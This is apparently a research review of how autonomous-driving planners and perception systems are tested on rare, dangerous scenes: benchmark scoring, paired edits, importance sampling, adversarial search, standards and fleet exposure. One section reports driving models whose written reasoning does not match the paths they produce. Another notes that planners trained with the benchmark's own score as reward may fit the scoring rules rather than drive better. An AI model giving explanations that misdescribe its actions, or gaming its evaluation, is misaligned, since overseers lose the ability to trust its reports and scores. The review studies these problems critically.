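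score = s × 0.1^max(D − 1, 0)

Here, s is the raters' score for that path. D is the larger of two ratios, one sideways and one lengthwise, each of which is the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed. At 25 miles per hour or more, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five seconds. All the limits are smaller at lower speeds. Waymo takes the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

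Because the minimum score is 4, the scores don't show how bad the worst plans are. A plan that drives into a cyclist gets at least 4, and so does one that takes a wrong turn on an empty road. An average of 8.135 could mean that every plan was fairly good, or that 31% of plans scored 4 and the rest were perfect.

Progress on the hidden test set has been slow. Of the 2025 entries that *WOD-E2E* describes, a system called Poutine scored highest, at 7.986. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May. Its smaller version scored 8.060 overall but only 7.251 on the Spotlight category, which people selected with the help of searches by Google's Gemini model. The best published result, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), is 8.135. (VLA stands for vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces a path or other actions.)

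### Moderately unusual scenes in nuReasoning

For *nuReasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro assessed the danger and rarity of over 100,000 clips from Motional's cars and gave each a score from 1 to 10. Experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them.

Most of the final clips are only moderately unusual. About 81% scored 5 or 6, which means the car had to slow down, yield or otherwise adjust but wasn't close to a collision. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10.

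The planning score multiplies two safety measures by a weighted average of three others:

score = C × R × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver)

C measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and R measures whether it stays on the drivable surface. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, scored 50.45 without training on the dataset. The older planner UniAD scored 55.65 after training on it, and the dataset's own model, nuVLA, scored up to 73.09.

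Alpamayo's overall score makes it look less safe than it was in the test. Its collision measure was 90.26, almost the same as the 90.22 of DiffusionDrive, a trained planner with an overall score of 57.86. Alpamayo lost most of its points for driving differently from the human, which may be a mistake or a reasonable choice, depending on the scene.

### Why ExceptionDrive uses pairs

Suppose a car in the nuScenes dataset is driving along a clear lane. An editing model adds a collapsed patch of road ahead but leaves the buildings, light and other traffic unchanged. The planner receives the original images and the edited ones, with the same navigation command and record of the car's movement. If it plans to drive straight on in the original but stop in the edited version, the edit caused the change.

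As with the paired routes in Fail2Drive, everything else stays the same, whereas separate recordings of damaged and intact roads might also differ in light, width or traffic. The planner could still react to a visual flaw in the edit. Adding harmless objects with the same editing model would help test for that.

Luo and colleagues tested seven research planners on hazards that included hidden pedestrians, blocked lanes and damaged roads. They measured how often the planned path entered the hazard and how far it shifted between the two versions. They also gave each plan a clearance score:

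clearance = 0 if the path enters the hazard, otherwise min(d / d_safe, 1)

where d is the smallest distance between the car and the hazard, and d_safe is the distance required.

| Planner | Plans that enter the hazard | Average clearance score | Average shift in path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.68 m |
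| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 1.25 m |

The planners reacted to the edits, but usually too little or in the wrong direction. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but still entered the hazard in nearly four out of five cases. ST-P3, from 2022, did slightly better than the newer planners that use language models.

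Bad edits are unlikely to explain failure rates this high, because people who inspected a random sample of 168 approved edits accepted 163. The choice of source scenes might explain some of the failures. Luo and colleagues started from 850 nuScenes scenes, and the usual nuScenes training split contains 700. Planners trained on that split may have memorised the original path, which can now lead through the hazard.

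The car's past movement could also mislead the planners, since it comes from a driver who had no reason to brake. *WOD-E2E* cites earlier findings that extending this movement into the future gives good results on nuScenes, even without camera images. A planner trained on nuScenes may therefore have learned to rely too little on the cameras. The results are strong evidence of a weakness in these research planners, but they can't be used to estimate how often a commercial robotaxi would drive into a hole.

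### Do models act on their stated reasoning?

Many recent driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path. A model might write that the car will slow down and move left because cones block the right side of its lane, then produce a path that continues straight ahead at the same speed.

Wagner and colleagues measured how often this happens:

1. The model writes its reasoning, including the steering and speed changes it intends, and then gives its planned path.
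2. A small language model turns the description of each action into a vector and matches it to the nearest of a fixed set of driving actions.
3. Simple rules work out which actions the planned path contains.
4. The researchers compare the two lists. They call a scenario fully coherent only if all four steering and speed actions match.

Each path also received a score from 0 to 10. A path like the human expert's gets up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable one that ignores the navigation instruction up to 4. A path that leaves the road gets 1, and one that crashes gets 0. In a separate simulator, this score correlated with results from complete drives (0.59), so it is a useful but rough guide to driving quality.

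The table includes models built for driving, models built for robots and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Luna. For the last column, the researchers used a simple vehicle model to turn the stated actions into a path.

| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Score for its own path | Score for its stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
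| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Misread explanations probably account for little of this gap. In a test on English paraphrases, the matching method was correct about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would correctly identify all four actions in about 96% of scenarios. Real explanations may be harder to match than isolated phrases, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

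When a vehicle model converted each model's stated actions into a path, that path scored higher than the model's own for eight of the ten models tested. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models usually reason well but fail to turn their reasoning into a path. The gain may instead come from the vehicle model producing better paths, which would help most where a model's own paths are poor. Consistent with this, the largest gain was for Molmo2-ER, which often copied the car's past path as its future one. Extracting the actions from each model's own path and using the vehicle model to redraw the path from them would help to separate the two explanations.

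The Alpamayo models planned the best paths, but following their explanations would have made those paths worse. Hiding the explanation from the part of the model that plans the path changed Alpamayo 2's score from 5.06 to 5.10, and Alpamayo 1.5's from 4.69 to 4.81. Most of the paths remained sensible even when the researchers made the explanations nonsensical. An engineer therefore can't rely on Alpamayo's written explanation to learn why the car moved as it did.

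### Fog and Indian roads

In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), Yoo, Huang and colleagues found over 600 published datasets of real driving from nearly 50 countries. Researchers mostly use a few of them, recorded in a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. In October 2026, Yoo and colleagues reported tests of recent models on some of the less-used datasets.

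Alpamayo 1.5 was tested on Seeing Through Fog, recorded in bad weather in northern Europe, and METEOR, recorded in India, without further training on either. The model misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users and had difficulty with unpredictable traffic. On other little-used datasets, SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model from Meta, failed to mark some local types of emergency vehicle and some road surfaces in bad weather.

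These are selected examples without failure rates, so they show that such errors occur but not how often. Yoo and colleagues measured rates in a separate test of vision-language models on the Seeing Through Fog dataset. They asked the models to name the weather in 800 images and accepted "fog" as correct for both light and dense fog. Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 96% of daytime images with dense fog and 56% with light fog. At night, those figures fell to 65% and 9%. Two other models recognised light fog at night in only 4% and 5% of images.

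A model that misnames the weather won't necessarily drive badly in it, since a car might slow down for poor visibility without using the word "fog". Some other errors in the test may come from ambiguous labels, such as calling a clear day snowy because snow lay on the road. Even so, reasoning about how to drive in fog doesn't help a model that can't recognise it, and the fog and SAM3 results count against the view of Wagner and colleagues that decision-making, rather than perception, is the bottleneck in rare scenes.

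### Can general reasoning replace missing examples?

Developers of reasoning models hope that general knowledge can help a system handle scenes missing from its driving data. For example, a model that has learned what a flood is from text and images might work out that it shouldn't drive into one.

Alpamayo provides the best evidence for this. It led the comparison on KITScenes LongTail without training on that dataset. It also produced the score of 8.135 on *WOD-E2E*, although its driving training used different cameras and a different vehicle. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* used rules to convert Waymo's images and the resulting paths, and trained a small controller on data from 120 Waymo frames. The controller adjusts how strongly the written reasoning influences the path at each step.

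A broadly trained model can drive well in unfamiliar recordings, but not necessarily because its reasoning made up for the missing examples. Alpamayo was also trained on a lot of ordinary driving, and it did slightly better on KITScenes LongTail without its explanations. Wagner and colleagues say that reasoning models generalise better than other planners, but AutoVLA, a reasoning model, scored lower than UniAD and DMAD, which don't generate reasoning. The better models also differ in size and training data.

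Reasoning seems to help during training. In *nuReasoning*, adding explanations to the training examples raised nuVLA's score from 64.98 to 73.09, although the model wrote no explanation while planning. A version that did write one scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for a similar model that didn't. It also took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 23 metres in that time. In this case, reasoning improved what the model learned from rare examples, so the model still needed those examples.

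Luo and colleagues found a larger benefit when they gave a vision-language model a written warning about the scene. The model chose an acceptable strategy in 70.71% of cases, up from 51.86% without it. But the warnings came from a second model that had a list of the benchmark's hazard types. The result suggests that a good list of hazards helps, but doesn't show what happens when a hazard isn't on the list.

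These results suggest that broad training reduces the number of rare examples a model needs, but they don't show that developers can leave those examples out. For the fallen rider, a developer would want to compare a model trained without any examples to the same model after training on a few dozen, testing both on fallen riders from other recordings.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

The 1,505 test segments in *WOD-E2E* aren't a random sample of dangerous scenes, because search rules and reviewers decided what to include. A planner's score is therefore weak evidence about how it handles kinds of scene that neither looked for. If the sample were random and a planner handled every segment safely, the zero-failure bound would put its failure rate in dangerous scenes below 0.2%, or below 2.2% for an average category of about 137 segments. Work zones also make up a large share of *nuReasoning*,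 which favors planners that handle them well.

The scores also don't account for how often a car meets each kind of scene. The overall score on *WOD-E2E* is the plain average of its eleven category scores, as *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* explains, so a common category counts no more than a rare one. Suppose a car meets roadworks once every 1,000 miles and an animal on the road once every 20,000. Planner A fails in 2% of roadworks scenes and 10% of animal scenes, while planner B fails in 6% and 4%. B has the lower average failure rate, 5% against 6%, but in a million miles A would fail about 25 times and B about 62 times. B could still be the safer planner if failures in animal scenes were much more dangerous than failures at roadworks.

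Public test scenes can also enter training. *UniUGP* (2025), a driving model from ByteDance, uses Lost and Found and *WOD-E2E* among its sources for both training and evaluation. This is legitimate if the training and test recordings don't overlap, but if a later model is trained on all public data, that data may include the test images. Waymo reduces this problem by hiding the test ratings and the last eight seconds of each test segment.

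Developers can still train for the score even when the test ratings are hidden. *DriveMA* used the ratings on the 479 public examples as its reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. Poutine also used the rating score as its reward. *NativeDrive* (2026) gives 7.86 as the best test score among the methods it lists that don't use reinforcement learning. The higher scores of methods that do use it may partly reflect better driving, but may also reflect a better fit to Waymo's scoring rules. A developer could check by asking new raters to judge the plans directly.

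### When a model chooses the scenes

When a model selects test scenes, the test set can contain too few of the scenes that the model fails to recognize. The results of Yoo and colleagues suggest that a developer who used Qwen3-VL-8B to find images of light fog at night would miss about nine out of ten of them. Her test set would contain very few images of a condition that other models also handle poorly, so a good score would be falsely reassuring.

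ExceptionDrive has a related gap. A vision-language model screens its scenes and rejects any edit that would make the right response ambiguous. This makes scoring easier but may exclude cases like the person with a hand on a stop sign's pole, where the hard part is working out what the situation requires.

In *nuReasoning*, experts agreed with 81.72% of Gemini's selections, but this figure doesn't measure how many good scenes Gemini missed. At that rate, they would have had to check about 24,500 clips to keep 20,000, leaving at least 75,000 that scored too low for review. If 1% of those showed a serious hazard, the dataset would be missing at least 750 such scenes. Reviewers could test this by watching 300 randomly chosen rejected clips, which would take two and a half hours. If they found no serious hazards, the zero-failure bound would put the share of rejected clips with one below 1%.

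## How should a limited test budget be spent on rare scenes?

A developer with a fixed number of simulator hours and track days will use nearly all of them on routine driving if she tests scenes as often as they occur on the road. But if she tests only the strangest scenes, she may neglect common ones in which a mistake could kill someone.

### Ranking scenes by risk

Abrecht and colleagues define risk by exposure and severity, but the developer should also consider whether someone else can prevent the harm. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on electronic faults, call this controllability. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so controllability depends mostly on other road users. Her ranking then uses

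risk = exposure × P(car mishandles the scene) × P(nobody else prevents the harm) × severity

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane 1,000 times per million miles, and a fallen rider blocks it once. If the car mishandles the van, other drivers nearly always make room, and the few collisions only damage the vehicles. The rider can't move out of the way. The table's weight column is the product of the other three, and all the numbers are illustrative.

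| Scene | Encounters per million miles | Chance that nobody else prevents the harm | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van blocking the lane | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Fallen rider | 1 | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |

If the car mishandled both scenes equally often, the rider would account for 90 times as much risk as the van, despite being 1,000 times rarer. This ranking depends heavily on the severity scale. If the rider's severity were 10 instead of 1,000, the rider's weight would be 9 and the van would rank first. Test data can't determine how many dented doors are as bad as one death, so the developer has to choose a scale and justify it.

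The weights don't directly give the number of tests. If she wants the most precise estimate of total risk that her budget allows, a standard result from survey statistics, Neyman allocation, gives

tests of scene i ∝ wᵢ × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / cᵢ)

Here w is the weight, p is the chance that the car fails and c is the cost of one test. If she expects the car to fail in 10% of van tests and 1% of rider tests, and the tests cost the same, she should run about 30 rider tests for every van test. If a rider test costs 100 times as much because it needs a dummy and a closed track, she should run only about 3. She doesn't know p in advance, so she would start with a small pilot and adjust. Once a scene has produced several similar failures, she should probably fix the software before paying to measure the failure rate more precisely.

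Part of the budget could also reasonably go to ordinary driving. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test basic skills, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are safer. If unusual conditions made up 1% of miles driven and 10% of crashes, they would have about 11 times as many crashes per mile as other driving.

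### Importance sampling

To rank scenes, the developer needs to estimate the car's probability of failure, which may be tiny for a good car. The simplest method is to run a simulator n times under realistic conditions and count the failures. When the failure probability p is small, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). If p is 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs.

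Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the test and then corrects for the change:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

F is 1 if run xᵢ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of that run on real roads, and Q is its probability in the test. The ratio P/Q is the run's weight.

Suppose a rider falls in front of the car on one real trip in 100,000, and the developer sets the simulator to make this happen on every trip. Each simulated fall then has a weight of 10⁻⁵. If the car hits the rider on 10% of the simulated trips, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁶. With a constant weight, the relative error depends only on q, the failure rate in the test:

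relative error = √((1 − q) / (nq))

At q = 0.1 this is √(9/n), so the developer needs 900 runs instead of 100 million to bring it down to 10%. About 90 of those runs end in a collision.

A tester has to use recordings of real driving to measure how often riders fall, because she needs that frequency to weight her simulation results. If she assumes riders fall on one trip in 100,000 and they fall on three, the true collision rate is three times her estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error.

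### When the weights break down

A single fall is easy to reweight, but a long drive contains many random choices by other people. The weight of the run is the product of the weights of those choices, so it can vary enormously.

Suppose another driver has a 1% chance of cutting in at each of many moments, and the simulator raises it to 10%. Every cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.1, and every moment without one multiplies it by 1.1. After 100 moments, a few runs with very large weights can dominate the total. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative is

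effective number of runs = n / average squared weight

In this example, the average squared weight is 1.09^m for m moments. A million runs have an effective sample size of about 420,000 with 10 moments, but only about 180 with 100. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They say this is why most tests of this kind cover only short segments with few other road users.

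The method also becomes unreliable if the test distribution rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose real failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶, half of them with fallen riders and half with children running out between parked cars. The developer has tuned her simulator to riders, and it produces a failure with a child in only one run in a million. In 900 runs she will almost certainly see none, so her estimate will be about half the true rate, and its calculated error will be misleadingly small. If one does occur, its weight of 0.5 will raise the estimate to over 500 times the true rate.

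*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) shows a milder version of this problem at a simulated intersection. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards failures it has already found, took too few samples from two groups of failures and too many from a rarer group between them. A diffusion model matched the true distribution better, scoring 0.89 on a density measure compared with 0.64 for the cross-entropy method, but it also missed some very rare failures.

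Learned samplers have their own long-tail problem. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained one model on collisions with cars arriving from four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were much more common and soon dominated the training data, and the model overlooked the other kinds. Training a separate model for each direction avoided this, but developers can do that only if they already know the kinds of failure.

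### Searching for failures

A developer who only wants to find failures and fix them can use adaptive stress testing, which researchers applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems before cars. At each step of a simulation, a search algorithm chooses disturbances, such as a pedestrian walking slightly faster or an error in a sensor reading. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for using improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely way to make the system fail. The search can use reinforcement learning or Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of choices more deeply than others.

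In *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to place a cyclist in front of a car in the CARLA simulator. The generator chooses four settings: two coordinates for the cyclist's starting position, the cyclist's direction, and how close the car must get before the cyclist starts moving. The reward increases as the cyclist gets closer to the car. A collision adds 10 points, and starting the cyclist too close to the car's route subtracts 20. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to choose high-scoring settings.

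The generator caused collisions more often than random settings did, adapted to new routes and speeds better than hand-designed scenarios, and was much faster than trying every combination on a grid. But Ding and colleagues found that it settles on only part of the dangerous region. For example, it may always place the cyclist on one side of the route even when either side would cause a crash. Six training runs from different starting values gave six different solutions.

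The test car used a simple controller that follows a set path and doesn't, by itself, brake for a cyclist. The experiment therefore shows that the generator can aim a cyclist at a car, but it is weak evidence that the generator could find the remaining faults in a capable driving system.

If such a search causes a collision in 80% of its runs, that figure measures how well the search finds collisions, not how often the car crashes on real roads. To estimate the real frequency, the developer needs to know how likely each run is on real roads and in the test, and the test must be able to produce every important kind of failure. A thousand collisions may also all come from one weakness, so the developer should group them by cause before deciding how much of the test budget to give each one.

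### Estimating frequency while searching

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) combines search with importance sampling. The other vehicles in the simulation behave naturally except at a few selected moments, when they become adversarial. Because most choices keep their real probabilities, most of the factors in a run's weight are 1. In the earlier example, changing the odds at only 3 of the 100 moments would make a million runs worth about 770,000 equally weighted runs, instead of 180.

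The vehicles still have to learn which moments to select. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on dense reinforcement learning, a method that removes the moments that aren't safety-critical from the training data. The method applies Liu and Feng's theorem on the curse of rarity.

The researchers tested real cars among virtual vehicles on closed tracks at the University of Michigan's Mcity and at the American Center for Mobility. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports 99.99% fewer test miles in its text, a factor of 10,000, but a factor of 1,000 in its headline. The factor varies by car because the miles that ordinary testing needs depend on how often the car crashes.

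The most complete successor is a two-part study that Liu, Wang and colleagues published in October 2026. The first part tests the car on set scenarios at several levels of difficulty, like a driving exam. The second simulates whole trips in traffic, makes other vehicles adversarial at selected moments, and reweights the results to estimate a crash rate.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. For the exam, they chose 14 skills and graded each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash. For cut-ins, they compared that braking with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded examples. They left out trivial cases and those no human driver could have handled, and sampled the hardest remaining cases more densely.

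Autoware passed 6 of the 14. It had no collisions with people at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of runs in which someone crossed elsewhere. These collision rates come from a deliberately difficult mix of cases, so they don't apply to ordinary streets.

The second test estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Before the test, the researchers had compared the crash rate of simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate of 3.00 in Michigan crash records. The test also revealed that a fault made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and Autoware's developers then fixed it.

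These results are strong evidence that Autoware isn't ready for public roads. They are a less demanding test of importance sampling, because a car that crashes every 330 miles would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation, enough to estimate its crash rate with a relative error of 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would require about 33 million miles. Importance sampling would be most useful for a car that safe, and testing it on one would better show whether its estimates stay accurate when crashes are rare.

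A simulation with a realistic overall crash rate can still contain unrealistic rare events. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in existing simulations of dangerous scenes, including in how people behave, how vehicles move and how often each kind of crash occurs. Its proposed system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes similar to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

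### Why perception often escapes the test

Most accelerated tests give the driving software a list of every nearby object with its exact position and speed. A rider lying in the lane is already on that list, so the test can't show whether the perception system would have detected the rider. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that their framework evaluates how a car decides and interacts when the rest of the system works without errors.

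Searching over lists of objects is more practical than searching over camera images. A list of ten objects may contain fewer than a hundred numbers, while one set of images from eight two-megapixel colour cameras contains about 48 million. Rendering those images takes time, and a search may need thousands of runs or more. Importance sampling also requires the real probability of each test case, which researchers can estimate for drivers cutting in at a given distance but not reliably for a particular pattern of pixels. And because of the domain gap, a detector may fail on a simulated image for reasons that don't exist on the road.

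Testing a real car among virtual vehicles has the same weakness. The car's cameras and lidar can't detect virtual vehicles, so the test system has to send their positions to the driving software.

*Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, by Song, Hu and colleagues, lists seven notable crashes between 2020 and 2025. It attributes three of them to the failure of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, to recognise a white truck. Two of the trucks had overturned. A simulator that gives the driving software a list of objects, including the truck, would miss this kind of failure because the software would not have to recognise the truck itself.

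Some tests partly address this by adding errors to the list. The two 2025 studies of diffusion models disturb the simulated car's observations until it crashes. This can show which errors are dangerous, but random errors in an object's position are very different from mistaking a person for debris. Researchers have also tried importance sampling on perception itself, and *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) cites an early paper on it.

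A developer could instead test perception and planning separately and combine the results:

risk per mile = P(scene) × P(late detection, given the scene) × P(death, given late detection)

A tester can use fleet recordings to estimate how often a rider appears, and real or staged encounters to estimate how often the system detects the rider too late. To estimate how often late detection is fatal, she can delay the rider's appearance on the object list in a simulator. If a rider appears once per million miles, the system detects 5% of them too late, and 60% of those late detections are fatal, this kind of scene alone would cause 3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is higher than RAND's 2013 figure for all US road crashes.

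She should do this separately for conditions such as day and night. Darkness might both make late detection more likely and leave other drivers less time to react. If so, multiplying the overall averages would give too low an answer.

### Scoring a detector by danger

Even when developers test perception directly, the usual score, average precision, can lead them to spend their budget on the wrong errors because it doesn't depend on where the car is going. A missed parked car 70 metres away counts as one missed object, and so does a missed child in front of the bumper. Averaging the scores across classes can stop many cars from outweighing a few children, but a child behind a school fence still counts as much as one in the road.

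Suppose 10 of 100 people in a test set are in the car's path. Detector A misses 5 people, all in the path, while detector B misses 10 people outside it. A has the higher recall, 95% against 90%. If each person in the path counts 20 times as much as each of the others, A's recall falls to 66% and B's rises to 97%.

Philion and colleagues proposed a way to avoid choosing such weights by hand in a 2020 paper on planner-centred metrics. They give a learned planner the true objects, then give it the detector's output for the same scene, and compare the paths it expects the car to take:

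score = Σₜ KL( path at time t, given true objects ‖ path at time t, given detected objects )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Missing a car in a distant car park hardly changes the expected path, so it adds little to the score, while missing a pedestrian ahead may add a lot. When this planner-centred score ranked errors differently from standard metrics, human judges agreed with its ranking 79% of the time.

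This is a clear improvement for common scenes, but the score depends on the planner. If the planner has never learned to avoid people lying in the road, removing a fallen rider from its input may not change its path, and the missed detection will look harmless. A developer should therefore check the planner on the rare scene before using it to judge a detector.

Criticality-weighted metrics can be computed without a planner. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023) weighted objects by their distance, direction and relative speed. When they compared nine detectors on the nuScenes dataset, the top detector in the usual ranking was not the best for safety in several settings. Breitenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to pixels in their weighted segmentation score.

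Abrecht and colleagues recommend that developers also build separate test sets for relevant situations, such as encounters with pedestrians, and check whether detections flicker between frames. Weighting alone can't compensate for missing scenes, since giving riders on the ground a weight of 1,000 has no effect if the test set contains none.

### What testers say they lack

Many testers seem to have this problem. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, published in late 2025, Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers, then asked some of them open questions about the shortcomings of their methods. A lack of diverse corner cases came up in 58.90% of the follow-up responses, more than any other general testing problem. One respondent wanted scenes such as a car driving fast through fog at night when a black animal crosses the road.

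The percentages imply that 58.90% is the share of responses that mentioned the problem (43 of 73), not the share of all participants. The sample also isn't representative, because the researchers received only 206 responses to 5,200 emails, many of them incomplete, and 59% of the final participants worked at research institutes.

Of the people who rated their perception tests, 79% rated them favourably, even though the complaint about corner cases came mainly from those who test perception or end-to-end systems. Both results make sense if testers trust their methods but have too few scenes to use them on. About half the follow-up responses also mentioned the gap between simulation and real driving, and one respondent said that tests without feedback make it hard to measure how perception errors affect the rest of the system.

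This is a reason for a developer with a limited budget to cap how many tests she runs on variations of one failure. She could reserve a fixed share of the budget for scenes that fit none of her existing categories, even though she can't yet rank those scenes by risk.

### When may testing stop?

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table gives an example of each combination.

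| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It passes a cyclist in daylight, as it did in tests | Tests have shown that it misses riders lying in the road at night |
| Unknown | It handles a damp road that nobody thought to test | It drives past a worker holding a loose stop sign, a case nobody has considered |

Developers search for unknown dangerous scenarios. Once a scenario is known, they change the system or its operational design domain so that the car handles or avoids it. Abrecht and colleagues explain how a scene becomes a hazard under the standard. A triggering condition, such as a sticker on a stop sign, exposes a weakness in the perception model. The model misses the sign, and the car may then fail to stop. Recording the whole chain helps developers choose a fix, because two missed signs can have different causes.

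Besides showing that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, she has to keep monitoring the cars after launch, both to check her estimate and to find new risks as roads change. The argument for ending pre-launch tests usually has four parts:

1. **A limit.** She states how much risk is acceptable and why.
2. **Known scenes.** She adds up the remaining risk from each, using cautious upper estimates.
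3. **Unknown scenes.** She shows that further driving and searching rarely reveal new dangerous kinds.
4. **Monitoring.** She explains how she will notice if these estimates are wrong, and when she will restrict or withdraw the cars.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems suggests a possible limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. In the earlier example, deaths involving fallen riders would alone be 7.5 times this limit.

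Suppose the developer allots a tenth of the total to fallen riders. If riders are equally common and late detections equally deadly, she can accept late detection in at most about 1 in 1,500 encounters. By the zero-failure bound, she could stop testing that scene after about 4,500 independent encounters without a late detection. Basing the stopping point on risk avoids a uniform target of, say, 1,000 tests per scene, which would be too low for some scenes and wasteful for others.

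Unknown scenes are harder to fit within the limit. If a million test miles reveal no new dangerous kind, the same bound means the car could still encounter new kinds up to 3 times per million miles. At that rate, deaths from new kinds would stay within half the EU figure only if fewer than 1 in 1,500 encounters were fatal, which the test miles can't establish. The developer would need other evidence, for instance that the car slows down or stops safely when it doesn't understand a scene. She could also start with a small fleet to limit the harm while she learns more, though each mile would be no safer.

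### UL 4600 and the rules for approval

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Koopman led the drafting of its first edition. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls that developers must consider, and it requires independent assessment, but it doesn't set a required number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. An assessor can therefore find that an argument is well supported while disagreeing with the risk the developer has chosen to accept.

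Liu and colleagues criticise UL 4600, along with other standards, for focusing too much on the vehicle and too little on its behaviour in traffic. This seems a little unfair, because a safety case can include any evidence about behaviour, including results from Liu and colleagues' own tests. Their criticism applies better to the lack of a common test that would let outsiders compare two companies' cars.

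Under the EU's 2022 regulation, an approval authority audits a manufacturer's safety management, checks its safety evidence and has the vehicle tested before launch. The manufacturer must also report safety problems after launch. The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is only indicative, and manufacturers may justify another measure.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, is more specific. In its original version, a car had to avoid hitting a vehicle that cut in if the time to collision was more than

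v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. The other vehicle's sideways movement also had to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. A rule this precise is easy to check, but regulators can write one only for a scenario they already know. The broader UN rules for automated driving systems, drafted for consideration in June 2026, therefore combine tests with a safety case, audits and monitoring on the road.

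These approaches all leave developers much freedom in choosing rare scenes and estimating exposure. Song and colleagues conclude that traceable evidence from validation is still insufficient. For each rare scene, a developer could at least record its assumed exposure, its severity weight, the number of independent tests, and whether real sensor data went through the perception system. An assessor could then see, for example, that 10,000 successful tests of a fallen rider had all bypassed the perception system by starting with the rider already on the object list.

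## What has robotaxi deployment shown about rare scenes?

After launch, a robotaxi fleet encounters scenes that its developer's tests left out, and a bigger fleet encounters them more often. Waymo's fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, still put the fleet at 4,000 in October 2026 and reported that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

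### How often a large fleet meets a rare scene

The expected number of encounters with a scene is

encounters = cars × miles per car × rate per mile

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Across 4,000 cars, that averages 12,500 miles per car each quarter. The true average is probably a little higher because the published mileage covers only five cities. The table uses illustrative rates and assumes that miles per car stay the same as the fleet grows.

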